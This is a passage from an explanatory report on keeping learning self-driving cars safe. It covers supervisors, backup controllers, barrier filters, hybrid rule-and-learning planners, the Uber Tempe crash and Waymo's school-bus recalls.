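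The rise at 50,000 steps is the most informative part of this result because the policy could already follow the road, but the supervisor still had to intervene when the traffic became unfamiliar. The supervisor therefore mattered most in the kind of situation this report examines. The evidence for the finished policy is weaker, because Li and colleagues illustrate the test drives with individual manoeuvres and give no success rate over repeated runs.

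In simulated trials, a human supervisor prevented most collisions but not all of them. A policy learning alone had about 7,400 collisions in a million steps, or roughly 370 per 50,000. A policy learning with a person ready to take over had about 32 in 50,000 steps. The course was hard, since a person who drove for all 50,000 steps still had 23 collisions.

This protection doesn't require engineers to define danger in advance, because the supervisor already knows what a developing mistake looks like. But the supervisor needs time to notice a problem and react. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the car covers 4 metres at 10 km/h and 21 metres at 50 km/h.

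### A trusted controller in reserve

In a Simplex arrangement, a simple controller that engineers trust replaces the learned policy near a safety boundary. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, built a version in which the policy also learns from its rescuer. Here is how their design would apply to a car that has 0.8 metres to spare on each side of its lane, with invented numbers:

1. Engineers define the safe region as anywhere within 0.8 metres of the lane's centre. A real definition would also limit the car's heading and sideways speed.
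2. They shrink this region to 60% of its size. The policy drives and explores as long as the car stays within 0.48 metres of the centre.
3. When the car reaches 0.48 metres, a monitor gives control to the backup controller.
4. The backup takes the car's current state and a model of how the car moves, and steers towards a point inside the smaller region, say 0.24 metres from the centre.
5. When the car is back inside the smaller region, the policy resumes. It also trains on the backup's actions, and the closer the car is to the boundary, the larger the share of training examples that come from rescues.

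The strip between 0.48 and 0.8 metres allows time for computing, communication and the steering motor. A vehicle drifting sideways at 24 cm per second takes 1.3 seconds to cross it.

This arrangement requires, in advance, a mathematical description of the safe region, a model of the vehicle, and a limit on how wrong that model can be. Mao and colleagues prove that the backup keeps the system safe if the model's error stays within the limit. They accept that the error may exceed this limit in conditions such as a snow squall, and they add a mechanism that estimates the error during operation and compensates for it. A safe region is much easier to define for a lane than for a pedestrian, because the region around a pedestrian moves whenever the pedestrian does.

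The physical test used a four-legged robot indoors. After 20 practice runs of 15 seconds each, the policy kept the robot safe with the backup switched off. With the backup on, the robot also withstood combinations of kicks, pushes and a payload of nearly 2 kg dropping onto its back. On simulated rough ground with patches of ice, the backup alone got the robot through the course safely in 56 seconds, and adding the learned policy cut the time to 45 seconds. The robot fell or hit something with each of four other learning methods. These results support the design, but a robot walking at about a third of a metre per second in a laboratory is very different from a car in traffic.

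### A limit on every action

A control barrier function restricts every action, so there is no sudden handover. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A safety filter then permits an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that action and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much is left. Even if it shrinks as fast as the condition allows, it follows $h_0 e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero.

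For a car approaching the stopped van, $h$ can be the gap $s$ minus the braking distance and 2 metres of clearance:

$$h = s - \frac{v^2}{2b} - 2$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ the braking that the engineers count on. If the car accelerates at $u$, the gap changes at a rate of $-v$ and the speed at a rate of $u$, so $\dot h = -v - vu/b$. Substituting this into the condition gives

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

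Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), $b$ is 4 m/s² and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. At a gap of 30 metres, $h$ is 15.5 and the filter allows acceleration of up to 2.2 m/s². At 20 metres and the same speed, $h$ is 5.5 and the car must brake at 1.8 m/s² or harder. If the policy proposes speeding up there, the filter replaces that command with braking at 1.8 m/s². At 14.5 metres, still at the same speed, $h$ is zero and the car must brake at the full 4 m/s².

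The filter's calculation depends on $b$, the braking deceleration it assumes. If ice limits braking to 1 m/s², the car needs 50 metres of braking to stop, so at a gap of 20 metres the filter calculates a margin of 5.5 metres when the car is actually 32 metres short. Engineers could set $b$ to 1 everywhere, but the car would then need a gap of at least 52 metres to travel at 36 km/h. The filter therefore gives poor protection during an experiment to measure grip, because it has to assume a value for grip beforehand.

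The filter also depends on detecting the obstacle in time. If a pedestrian steps out from behind the van 5 metres ahead, $h$ is negative from the start and braking cannot prevent the collision. Engineers can make the car slow down beside any van that might hide someone, but doing so means writing a driving rule.

The research group from the campus trial later put a barrier filter on an unmanned ground vehicle, in a method called SOAR-Flow (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Safe Execution*). Because the controller works in steps, the condition becomes $h_{k+1} \ge \rho h_k$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The policy proposes a nearby point to drive to. The filter predicts the vehicle's path to that point and looks for another point if the path would break the condition. The path must also end in a state from which a backup controller could keep the vehicle safe, so this design needs a trusted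 controller too.

A person drove the vehicle around obstacles 24 times, 12 times on each side, and the team cloned a policy from these drives. The policy then kept learning, with the filter in place, on two new layouts, one that blocked a passing side and one that required a figure of eight. Whenever the filter corrected it, the policy trained towards the correction. It also learned to avoid situations that usually lead to corrections.

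The table shows what percentage of 20 runs succeeded. The learned policies ran without the barrier filter in these tests, though a conventional controller still tracked the points they output.

| Controller | One side blocked | Figure of eight | Corner not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy cloned from the 24 drives | 85 | 65 | 55 |
| Fixed controller with the barrier condition | 100 | 95 | 85 |
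| SOAR-Flow after online learning | 100 | 100 | 95 |

On the blocked layout, the filter corrected 4.3% of the cloned policy's decisions and 0.7% of SOAR-Flow's. This is good evidence that a vehicle can improve by practising while a filter corrects its decisions. SOAR-Flow's 10-point lead over the fixed controller on the new corner is weak evidence, because it is a difference of only two runs. In one of its failures there, the fixed controller hit the second of two obstacles even though it was using the barrier condition.

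Such a failure is mathematically possible. The proof holds only if the filter finds an acceptable path at every step and the model is accurate. If the model's error lowers the margin $h$ by up to $\epsilon$ per step, $h$ can eventually fall to $-\epsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and an error of 2 cm, that is 20 cm past the boundary. Extra clearance would cover this, but setting it requires knowing how large the error can be.

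The protections therefore depend on the expert knowledge that learning was supposed to replace. The policy learns to drive within limits that engineers wrote into a barrier or backup controller, or that a human supervisor sets by judgement. None of the vehicle trials came close to dense public traffic. The campus trial took place around real road users but relied on a person to protect them, and the barrier-filter trial used fixed obstacles on prepared layouts.

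### How a company can experiment instead

A company can get much of the information it needs without letting a learning policy explore in traffic. On a closed track, engineers can wet the road, lay out a fallen load and pull a dummy pedestrian out from behind a van. The tyres and brakes are real, so the track works well for the braking tests described in the previous section, but engineers learn little there about how strangers respond, because everyone on the track knows about the test.

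On public roads, safety drivers can supervise a policy that stays fixed during the drive. Engineers later examine the moments when the driver took over and use them to retrain the policy.

In shadow mode, a new policy runs on the car's computer and receives live sensor data, but another system or a person drives. Suppose the driver waits behind the delivery van when the shadow policy would have pulled out. The software records the difference, and engineers can check whether the gap was long enough. This exposes the new policy to real and sometimes very unusual scenes without putting anyone at risk.

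However, shadow mode is an open-loop test. The driver keeps the car on course, so the shadow policy's small errors cannot build up. The recording shows what the policy would have tried but not what would have happened next, such as whether the oncoming driver would have slowed down if the car had pulled out.

Engineers can replay a recording with altered actions to estimate what would have happened if the car had acted differently. They load the recording into a simulator, have the car pull out, and simulate the rest. How far the car would have travelled is usually easy to predict from physics. The oncoming driver's response comes from a model, and if that model is wrong about drivers like this one, repeating the simulation won't correct the error.

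Only driving on the road can settle the remaining uncertainty, so developers release a new version in stages. A few cars get it first, perhaps in one district and in good weather, and more follow if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 50 cars each drive 200 km a day for 30 days without a crash. That is 300,000 km, and a common statistical rule (divide 3 by the distance) puts the upper limit on the crash rate, at 95% confidence, at one per 100,000 km. To show that the new version crashes less often than American drivers, who have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, the same cars would need to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash, which would take about eight months. Staged release can catch common faults quickly, but a rare one will probably reach the whole fleet.

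Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any deployed car changes its own driving policy during a trip, because companies disclose little about their software. A strong reason not to allow such changes is that all the evidence from tracks, shadow mode and early releases concerns one fixed version, and a car that rewrote its policy would no longer be running the version that was tested. Updating an estimate of tyre grip is a much smaller change, because the policy that uses the estimate stays the same.

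Wayve's development also suggests that companies learn more from recorded driving than from trial and error on the road. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that Wayve's model could soon drive round the block and respond to traffic lights with less than 40 hours of driving data from around Cambridge. The University of Cambridge now describes Wayve models trained on tens of petabytes of real-world data.

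### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing unfinished software on public roads, with a single safety driver as the main protection. The car was on its second lap of an established test route, so it was not exploring in the reinforcement-learning sense, but the test still exposed the public to unfinished software.

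The main sequence of events comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The entries from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds and at 0.2 seconds come from *Blind Spot*, a shorter account of the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). |
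| 1.5 | The system planned to swerve around her, treating her as stationary. |
| Just under 1.5 | It identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. |
| 1.2 | The car was still travelling at 40 mph. |
| 1 | The safety driver looked back at the road. |
| 0.2 | The system alerted the safety driver that it was slowing down. |
| 0.02 | The safety driver began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. |

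The system tracked Herzberg throughout but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking in such a case and relied on the safety driver to intervene, but the alert came when the car was less than 4 metres from her. At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 59 metres to stop, so the driver would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

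The safety driver had been looking down at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes by then, and the NTSB described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. This tendency is a serious weakness in human takeover as a protection. During the first minutes of the Tianjin trial, the vehicle needed constant correction, which keeps a supervisor alert. A supervisor whose car needs help once a month has almost nothing to do, but must then respond correctly within a second or two.

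Uber could have planned for this. Its engineers had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it, and the NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection. Volvo's system could have served as the simple, independent backup that Simplex calls for, and after the crash Uber made it available during automated driving. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and failure to address complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

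Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, Fortune reports. Replay can test this kind of claim fairly well, since it depends mainly on what the system would have recognised before she could react to the car. But engineers who revise their software after a crash will make sure it handles that crash, so the claim is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar situation.

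### People who did not agree to take part

A safety driver accepts the risk of a test as part of the job, and a passenger can decline the ride. Herzberg did not have that choice, nor does a cyclist who shares a road with a test car. This objection is stronger when the experiment is deliberate. If a car brakes hard to test its grip, the driver behind bears part of the risk, while the car's own passengers get most of the benefit.

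The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. The NTSB testified to the US Senate's commerce committee that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, about 100 a day, and that most of these deaths could be directly linked to human error. If automated cars would eventually prevent a tenth of such deaths, each year of delay would mean more than 3,600 additional deaths. People also share the road with learner drivers without having agreed to it, because nobody can learn to drive entirely off the road.

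This is a good argument for some public testing if three conditions hold: the technology will become safer than human drivers, testing on public roads will make that happen sooner, and no safer method can supply the same information. Uber's decisions before the crash did not meet the last condition. A second crew member and working emergency brakes would have cost money and perhaps caused some false alarms, but they would probably not have delayed the technology by as much as a year. The number of lives at stake in the long run cannot justify a risk that a company could have removed cheaply.

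Nobody can ask every pedestrian in a city for consent, so public oversight has to take its place. In a letter to the National Transportation Safety Board, NHTSA (2020), the US road safety regulator, wrote that the board had asked it to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing a developmental system on public roads, and to set up a process for evaluating those assessments. The request for evaluation matters more, because a company that wants to start testing is not a neutral judge of its own readiness.

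## Does combining rules with learning remove the weaknesses of each?

A hybrid planner combines written rules with learned components, so that the learned components can find a way forward when the rules get stuck and the rules can catch the learned components' mistakes. The barrier filters and backup controllers that protect a car while it experiments work this way. The most important difference between hybrids is which component makes the final decision, because the car carries out that component's mistakes.

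### Rules first, learning when they fail

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* presents a hybrid called PDM+PPO alongside its benchmark. At every step, the hybrid runs PDM-Closed and normally executes the best of the 15 plans. If all 15 score zero, because each one causes a collision, leaves the road or makes no progress, the hybrid uses a self-play policy instead. It simulates the policy's eight most probable actions for one second each, using the same constant-velocity forecasts as PDM-Closed, and executes the action with the best score.

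All 15 plans end in a standstill behind the delivery van, so the policy can try to steer out. The table shows the results of this approach on BehaviorBench's 1,000 interactive scenes.

| Planner | Reached goal, IDM traffic (%) | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic (%) | Reached goal, replayed traffic (%) | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 25 | 1.7 | 21 | 3.1 |
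| Self-play policy | 80 | 4.0 | 64 | 21.2 |
| PDM+PPO | 67 | 0.5 | 57 | 14.6 |

In IDM traffic, the hybrid reached its goal far more often than PDM-Closed and caused fewer collisions than either of its components. In replayed traffic, it caused nearly five times as many collisions as PDM-Closed. Replayed vehicles cannot brake, which exaggerates the danger, but the hybrid evidently kept some of the policy's tendency to depend on other vehicles giving way. Its overall score was still higher than those of both components in 15 of the 16 combinations of scenes and traffic.

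The gains were much smaller on the older benchmarks. PDM+PPO scored 92.5 on Val14, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, and 43.2 on interPlan, compared with 41.7. The interPlan difference is little more than a single scene can contribute to the score. On interPlan, PDM+PPO avoided more collisions than either component, but it covered no more of the route than PDM-Closed, while the learned policy alone covered much more.

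This is probably partly because the condition for handing control to the policy is narrow. In a lane-change scene, PDM-Closed can keep driving in the wrong lane, so its plans score above zero and the policy never takes over. nuPlan also ran too slowly for the planner to simulate eight actions, so the hybrid executed the policy's most probable action without checking it.

### Learning proposes and rules choose

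In Pluto, a neural network proposes many paths and attaches a confidence to each. The planner keeps the most promising ones, simulates how the car would follow them, and excludes those that lead to an at-fault collision. It then picks the path with the highest value of

$$\text{rule score} + \alpha \times \text{confidence}$$

where the rule score covers progress, comfort and traffic rules, and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight.

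Suppose, with invented numbers, that the delivery van is parked half on the pavement. The network gives a confidence of 0.6 to swinging into the oncoming lane, 0.3 to waiting and 0.1 to squeezing past within the lane. The rules exclude the first path because of an oncoming car, and score waiting at 0.5 and squeezing past at 0.7. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, waiting totals 0.59 and squeezing past 0.73, so the car takes the path that the network rated lowest. The rules only choose among the paths the network proposes, so they can't help if none of those paths is good.

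This selection helps a great deal in ordinary traffic. In the results listed in *Sequence of Expert* (2025), the rules raised Pluto's Val14 score from 88.8 to 92.8 in what appears to be replayed traffic, and from 78.0 to 89.8 in IDM traffic. They also more than doubled the computing time.

The evidence from unusual scenes is mixed. On interPlan, *FlowDrive* (2025) reports a score of 43 for Pluto with its rules, while *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 for what appears to be Pluto without them. These figures come from different papers, and the gap is equivalent to only about four scenes, so they don't show that the rules do harm. In the dashcam roadworks, the rules raised Pluto's score from 33 to slightly above PDM-Closed's 53. Rules may help most when a strange scene still calls for ordinary good driving, such as keeping clear of cones, and least when the right manoeuvre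 breaks a rule in the scoring formula.

Pluto's check also depends on the component it checks. The same network proposes the paths and predicts how other road users will move, and the rules use those predictions to look for collisions. If the network fails to predict that a pedestrian will step out, it may propose driving on, and the plan will then pass the check.

Engineers can also use rules during training. *Plan-R1* (2025) observes that Pluto and another imitation planner copy speeding from recordings of human drivers, and it uses reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards to correct such habits. Its planner scored 87.7 on Val14 in IDM traffic. Adding an existing rule-based refinement step at driving time, without tuning it, raised the score to 93.5. A policy trained with rules can therefore still benefit from applying rules while it drives.

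### Switching and weighting

SAH-Drive runs PDM-Closed alongside a diffusion model that generates paths. It scores the best plan from each with PDM-Closed's formula and grades it excellent, ordinary or poor:

1. If only one plan is poor, the other planner drives.
2. If both are poor, the learned planner drives, in the hope of finding a way out.
3. If neither is poor, a running record of each planner's past scores decides.
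4. If the rules score excellently several times in a row, they take control back.

The number of learned paths doubles when the best one scores below a threshold and halves when the best one scores above it. The learned planner drove 7% of the time in one ordinary scene and 43% of the time in one overtaking scene.

SAH-Drive scored 64 on interPlan, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. It improved greatly on PDM-Closed's weakest scenes, scoring 78 rather than 9 in the overtaking scenes and 44 rather than 0 in the accident scenes. But switching between the planners contributed little. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the learned planner alone scored 62 and the rule-based planner alone scored 40. The learned planner still relied on rules, because it used PDM-Closed's formula to choose among its paths. The results suggest that PDM-Closed's scoring was adequate for many of these scenes and that its main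 problem was having too few paths to score.

On Val14, SAH-Drive scored 90 in IDM traffic, two points below PDM-Closed, so the extra flexibility slightly reduced performance in ordinary driving. Most of its planning steps take about a tenth of a second, similar to PDM-Closed, but the slowest take around a second. The simulator pauses until each step is finished, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 14 metres in a second.

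SAH-Drive can also average the two planners' best paths, giving much more weight to the one with the higher score. The weighting has to be strong because the average of a path around the van and a path that stops behind it may lead into the van's rear corner. ALVINN had the same problem at forks in the road.

*RuleFuser* (2024) instead averages the probabilities from a rule-based planner and a learned network, giving the network more influence on familiar roads. It starts with the planner's probabilities for the possible paths and treats them as if they came from a number of past observations. The network then adds its own observations, many when the scene resembles its training data and few when it doesn't.

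Suppose the rules contribute 10 observations for a car behind the van, 8 for waiting and 2 for passing. On a familiar street the network adds 90, of which 72 favour passing, so the probability of passing is 74%. On an unfamiliar street the same share of the network's observations favours passing, but it adds only 2, of which 1.6 are for passing, so the probability falls to 30%. These numbers are invented, but in *RuleFuser*'s example, the network gets so little weight in unfamiliar scenes from Singapore that the rules largely determine the outcome.

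Combining rules with learning makes sense in a new city, where rules about following distance and lane-keeping still apply. It is less useful at a crash site, where the rules may work as poorly as the network.

### Language models as a source of common sense

Large language models have learned from text a good deal of the everyday knowledge that McCarthy found missing from expert systems, so researchers have tried using them to supply it.

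Hallgarten and colleagues built a planner for interPlan that combines a language model with PDM-Closed. Software describes the scene, the car's state and its route in words. Once a second, the language model chooses whether to follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake the obstacle, or stop and wait. The software first removes impossible options, such as merging left when there is no left lane. PDM-Closed then calculates the path and speed for the chosen manoeuvre ten times a second. The language models received no driving training for this task.

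The score depended heavily on the language model. The hybrid scored 53 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, 48 with the 13-billion-parameter version, and 40 with GPT-3.5, slightly below PDM-Closed alone. The GPT-3.5 hybrid did best of the three in construction zones but worst at squeezing past parked vehicles. All three hybrids reached the required lane in over 40% of the lane-change scenes, whereas PDM-Closed never did. But they avoided collisions in only 77% to 87% of those scenes, while PDM-Closed avoided them in all.

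When the same language models produced the path directly, after some training on ordinary scenes, they scored between 16 and 22 and drove in a straight line. The hybrid therefore depended heavily on its rules. The language models also often switched between overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck behind the obstacle, and their choices often contradicted their own analysis of the scene. These models are several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

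In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) tested both a newer language planner and a better set of rules. Their rule-based planner, RAD, extends PDM-Closed by searching the map for routes at every step, considering neighbouring lanes (including oncoming ones), and favouring plans that end closer to the destination. It also adds a library of path shapes taken from recorded driving. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for driving against traffic or leaving the permitted area.

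Their language planner, LAD, uses a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It receives encoded lists of lanes and objects and chooses a path from a fixed library. It can first write a short text about what the car is doing, but a safety system can interrupt it and get a path at any time. Choosing a path took 43 milliseconds without text, 102 with up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) and 222 with up to 40. At 50 km/h, the car travels 0.6, 1.4 and 3.1 metres in those times. The times are for LAD alone, on a workstation graphics card, and don't include processing sensor data.

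The combined planner adds LAD's path, and variations on it, to the rule-based candidates and uses a rule-based formula to choose among them. It scored 74 on interPlan. RAD alone scored 72 and LAD alone 40, so almost all of the improvement over PDM-Closed came from better rules. The two-point gain over RAD alone is equivalent to less than two full scenes, so it only weakly supports Ghosh and colleagues' argument that language helps most in scenes that require social understanding.

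Results from LAD's development suggest the same. Giving the network data on stationary objects such as cones and barriers raised its score on Test14-hard from 59.7 to 68.5, while adding the language model and its two kinds of language training raised it from 68.9 to 70.8.

RAD's result also suggests that a planner may get through the accident scenes without identifying a collision, as long as it can detect that its lane is blocked and is allowed to use another one briefly. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as a blockage, which brings back the problem of the queue at a red light. RAD's designers also had interPlan's published failures to work from, although they tuned the planner on separate scenes. Its score is therefore good evidence that engineers can fix known gaps, but much weaker evidence about gaps that nobody has found.

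### Inherited blind spots

The main objection to these designs is that a filter written by experts has the same blind spots as the experts, and that a switch works only if it activates at the right time. The interPlan scores partly test this objection. A dash means the papers above give no separate figure.

| Planner | What makes the final decision | All scenes | Overtaking | Accidents | Pedestrians |
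|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 31 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 9 | 0 | 48 |
| PDM+PPO | Learned policy if all the rules' plans fail | 43 | – | – | – |
| Pluto | Rules, from learned paths | 43 | – | – | – |
| Llama (7 billion) with PDM-Closed | Rules, for a manoeuvre the model chose | 53 | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| SAH-Drive | Switch | 64 | 78 | 44 | 47 |
| RAD | Rules | 72 | – | – | – |
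| RAD-LAD | Rules, from learned and rule-based paths | 74 | – | – | – |

The pedestrian column supports the objection. The hybrids built on PDM-Closed inherited its short horizon and its assumption that waiting pedestrians will stay put, and they did no better than it did in these scenes. All three language models produced a score of 48. A language model could have told the car to stop, and it is common sense to expect people to step out at a bus stop. Plain IDM, which uses neither search nor learning, scored 66.

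The same assumption causes the opposite error in PDM+PPO. When its developers simulated the policy's actions for longer than a second, scores on the interactive scenes fell. They attribute the drop to forecasts in which nobody responds to the car, which make merging look more dangerous than it is. The constant-velocity forecast therefore underestimates the risk with the pedestrian and overestimates it with a driver who would make room.

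The objection is weaker when the two components make different mistakes. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous path in 1 scene out of 1,000, and a rule-based check misses 1 dangerous path in 100. If the errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through in 1 scene out of 100,000. But if half of the dangerous paths come from errors in a forecast that the check also uses, the check misses all of that half, and a dangerous path gets through in about 1 scene out of 2,000. An independent sensor or forecast may therefore improve safety more than another rule.

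Most of these switches don't try to recognise unfamiliar situations. PDM+PPO detects that the rules have run out of acceptable plans, and SAH-Drive detects that a plan scores badly. Both signals work when the car is stuck, because lack of progress is easy to measure. But when a car is about to hit a pedestrian it predicted would stand still, its plan scores well and nothing triggers a switch. *RuleFuser* and the ensemble tested on CARNOVEL do try to measure unfamiliarity, but a network's estimate of it can also be wrong. Hybrids have so far done more to prevent cars from getting stuck than to prevent collisions that neither component predicts.

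### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some safety rules assume the worst behaviour from other drivers within stated limits, rather than predicting what they will probably do. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published the best-known set in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It covers following distance, cutting in, right of way and places where the view is blocked. Engineers can add RSS as an outer layer to any planner, learned or rule-based. The layer leaves the planner unrestricted while the situation is safe by the RSS definition, and requires a set response, usually braking, when it isn't.

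For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this comes out negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ before it reacts, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$.

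Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, $\rho$ is 0.5 seconds, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 and $b_{\max}$ is 8. During the reaction time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The safe distance is

$$10.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ m}$$

which is a gap of two seconds. If the car keeps this distance and every assumption holds, it cannot run into the car in front. Unlike a score from simulated driving, this is a proof, and it applies even to a street that nobody has recorded.

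The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the rear car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 88.2 metres to stop from 21 m/s, and the safe distance becomes about 73 metres. At the 40-metre gap, it would hit the stopped car at about 46 km/h. If the road is slippery enough to limit the front car to 2.5 m/s² as well, 18 metres is enough. The danger arises when the front car can brake harder than the rear one, for example because the rear car has worn tyres or the front car is on a clear patch of road.

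An unfamiliar event can also make the assumption about the front car wrong. If that car hits a fallen load and stops almost at once, the rear car needs about 65 metres. Engineers could choose more cautious values, but a 73-metre gap takes 3.7 seconds to cover at this speed, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it. Each time, the outer layer would make the car drop back again.

Like the barrier filter, RSS depends on accurate sensing. It aims to ensure that the car doesn't cause a crash, but the car can still be in one if other drivers break the rules. RSS also doesn't help a car decide whether to pass a delivery van, so a car with only RSS and a cautious planner could stay safely behind the van indefinitely.

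### What the companies say they use

Companies' accounts of their own software are useful for learning which part of it makes the final decision, but outsiders can check very little in them.

In December 2025, Waymo described a driving system built around a learned model. One part of the model processes sensor data quickly, while a vision-language model interprets scenes that need more thought. Both feed a component that predicts how other road users will move and generates paths for the car. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane beside it may be empty but turning round may be wiser. Waymo says a separate layer on the car validates the paths, but its account does not make clear how much of that layer engineers wrote by hand.

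Tesla describes the most fully learned system of the five. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, wrote in October 2025 that a single network turns camera images and other inputs into driving commands. He argued, for example, that the trade-off between driving through a large puddle and entering the oncoming lane to avoid it is hard to write as a rule but easy to learn from human driving. Tesla could still use rules to check the network's commands, but it has published little about whether it does or what those checks cover.

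Wayve says its network has no hand-coded rules, but a car that uses it may still be a hybrid, because the carmaker can add its own protections. Nissan announced in 2025 that its next driver-assistance system, planned for 2027, would combine Wayve's software with Nissan's own lidar-based collision-avoidance technology.

Mobileye gives written rules a more formal role by using RSS to limit what its learned components may do. In January 2026 it described a slower vision-language model that provides guidance to the planner in complicated scenes but is outside the safety-critical part of the system. An error by that model should therefore lead to a poor choice of manoeuvre, not an unsafe distance, if the safety layer's assumptions hold.

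In January 2026, NVIDIA, which supplies both chips and driving software, described how the Mercedes-Benz CLA switches between two driving systems. A learned system handles the main driving task while a conventional one runs in parallel. According to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an evaluator determines whether the learned system is confident enough to drive, and otherwise the car falls back on the conventional one. In principle, this provides the independence that Pluto's check lacks. In an unfamiliar situation, though, it helps only if the evaluator detects that the learned system can't handle the situation, and if the conventional system can.

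## What has happened when deployed fleets met the unexpected?

When a company recalls a car in the United States, it has to report the particular failure to NHTSA, not just describe its software in general terms. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall usually means a software update that the company installs on its own cars. Waymo has the country's leading driverless fleet, and its filings are the best public record of how driverless cars behave in situations their makers did not expect. But Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its recalls over school buses, flooded roads and freeway roadworks, so outsiders have to infer the cause from the rest of the form.

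### A towed pickup and a school bus

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, so the pickup stuck out across two lanes. Waymo said the pickup was facing one way while moving another, and its software mispredicted where the pickup would go. The company updated its fleet and issued a recall. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists this recall alongside another over poles and similar fixed objects.

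Pickups and tow trucks are both common, so this was a new combination of familiar things. Waymo attributed the collisions to a prediction error but did not say what kind of prediction method made it. A learned model could have made this mistake, and so could a formula that assumes vehicles travel the way they point. Unlike two human drivers, both cars ran the same software, so the second repeated the first one's mistake.

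The school-bus failures are the best-documented case of a fault that arose between two components. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A car with no safety operator inside came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped bus. It stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side past the stop arm.

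Waymo gave its explanation that December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way.

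The filing doesn't say whether either component was learned. The prediction method probably was, given how Waymo describes its system, while engineers seem to have specified the priority features. If so, a sensible rule began to fail when a learned component sent it different inputs. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the street scene was familiar, but the priority features were receiving predictions they had not received before.

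Waymo's remedy was to rank staying still for a school bus above keeping out of other vehicles' way. The company installed the change on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the earlier behaviour.

The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 when Waymo announced the recall, and Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the count had reached 23 by late January, with some of them after the update. One of these later cases had quite a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it:

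1. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road.
2. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove on past the extended stop arms.

The car had stopped correctly and its software had identified the right question, so the person helping remotely made the immediate error. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop. Remote help is meant to handle cases that neither rules nor learning can settle, but it can also be wrong, and here it overrode a correct response.

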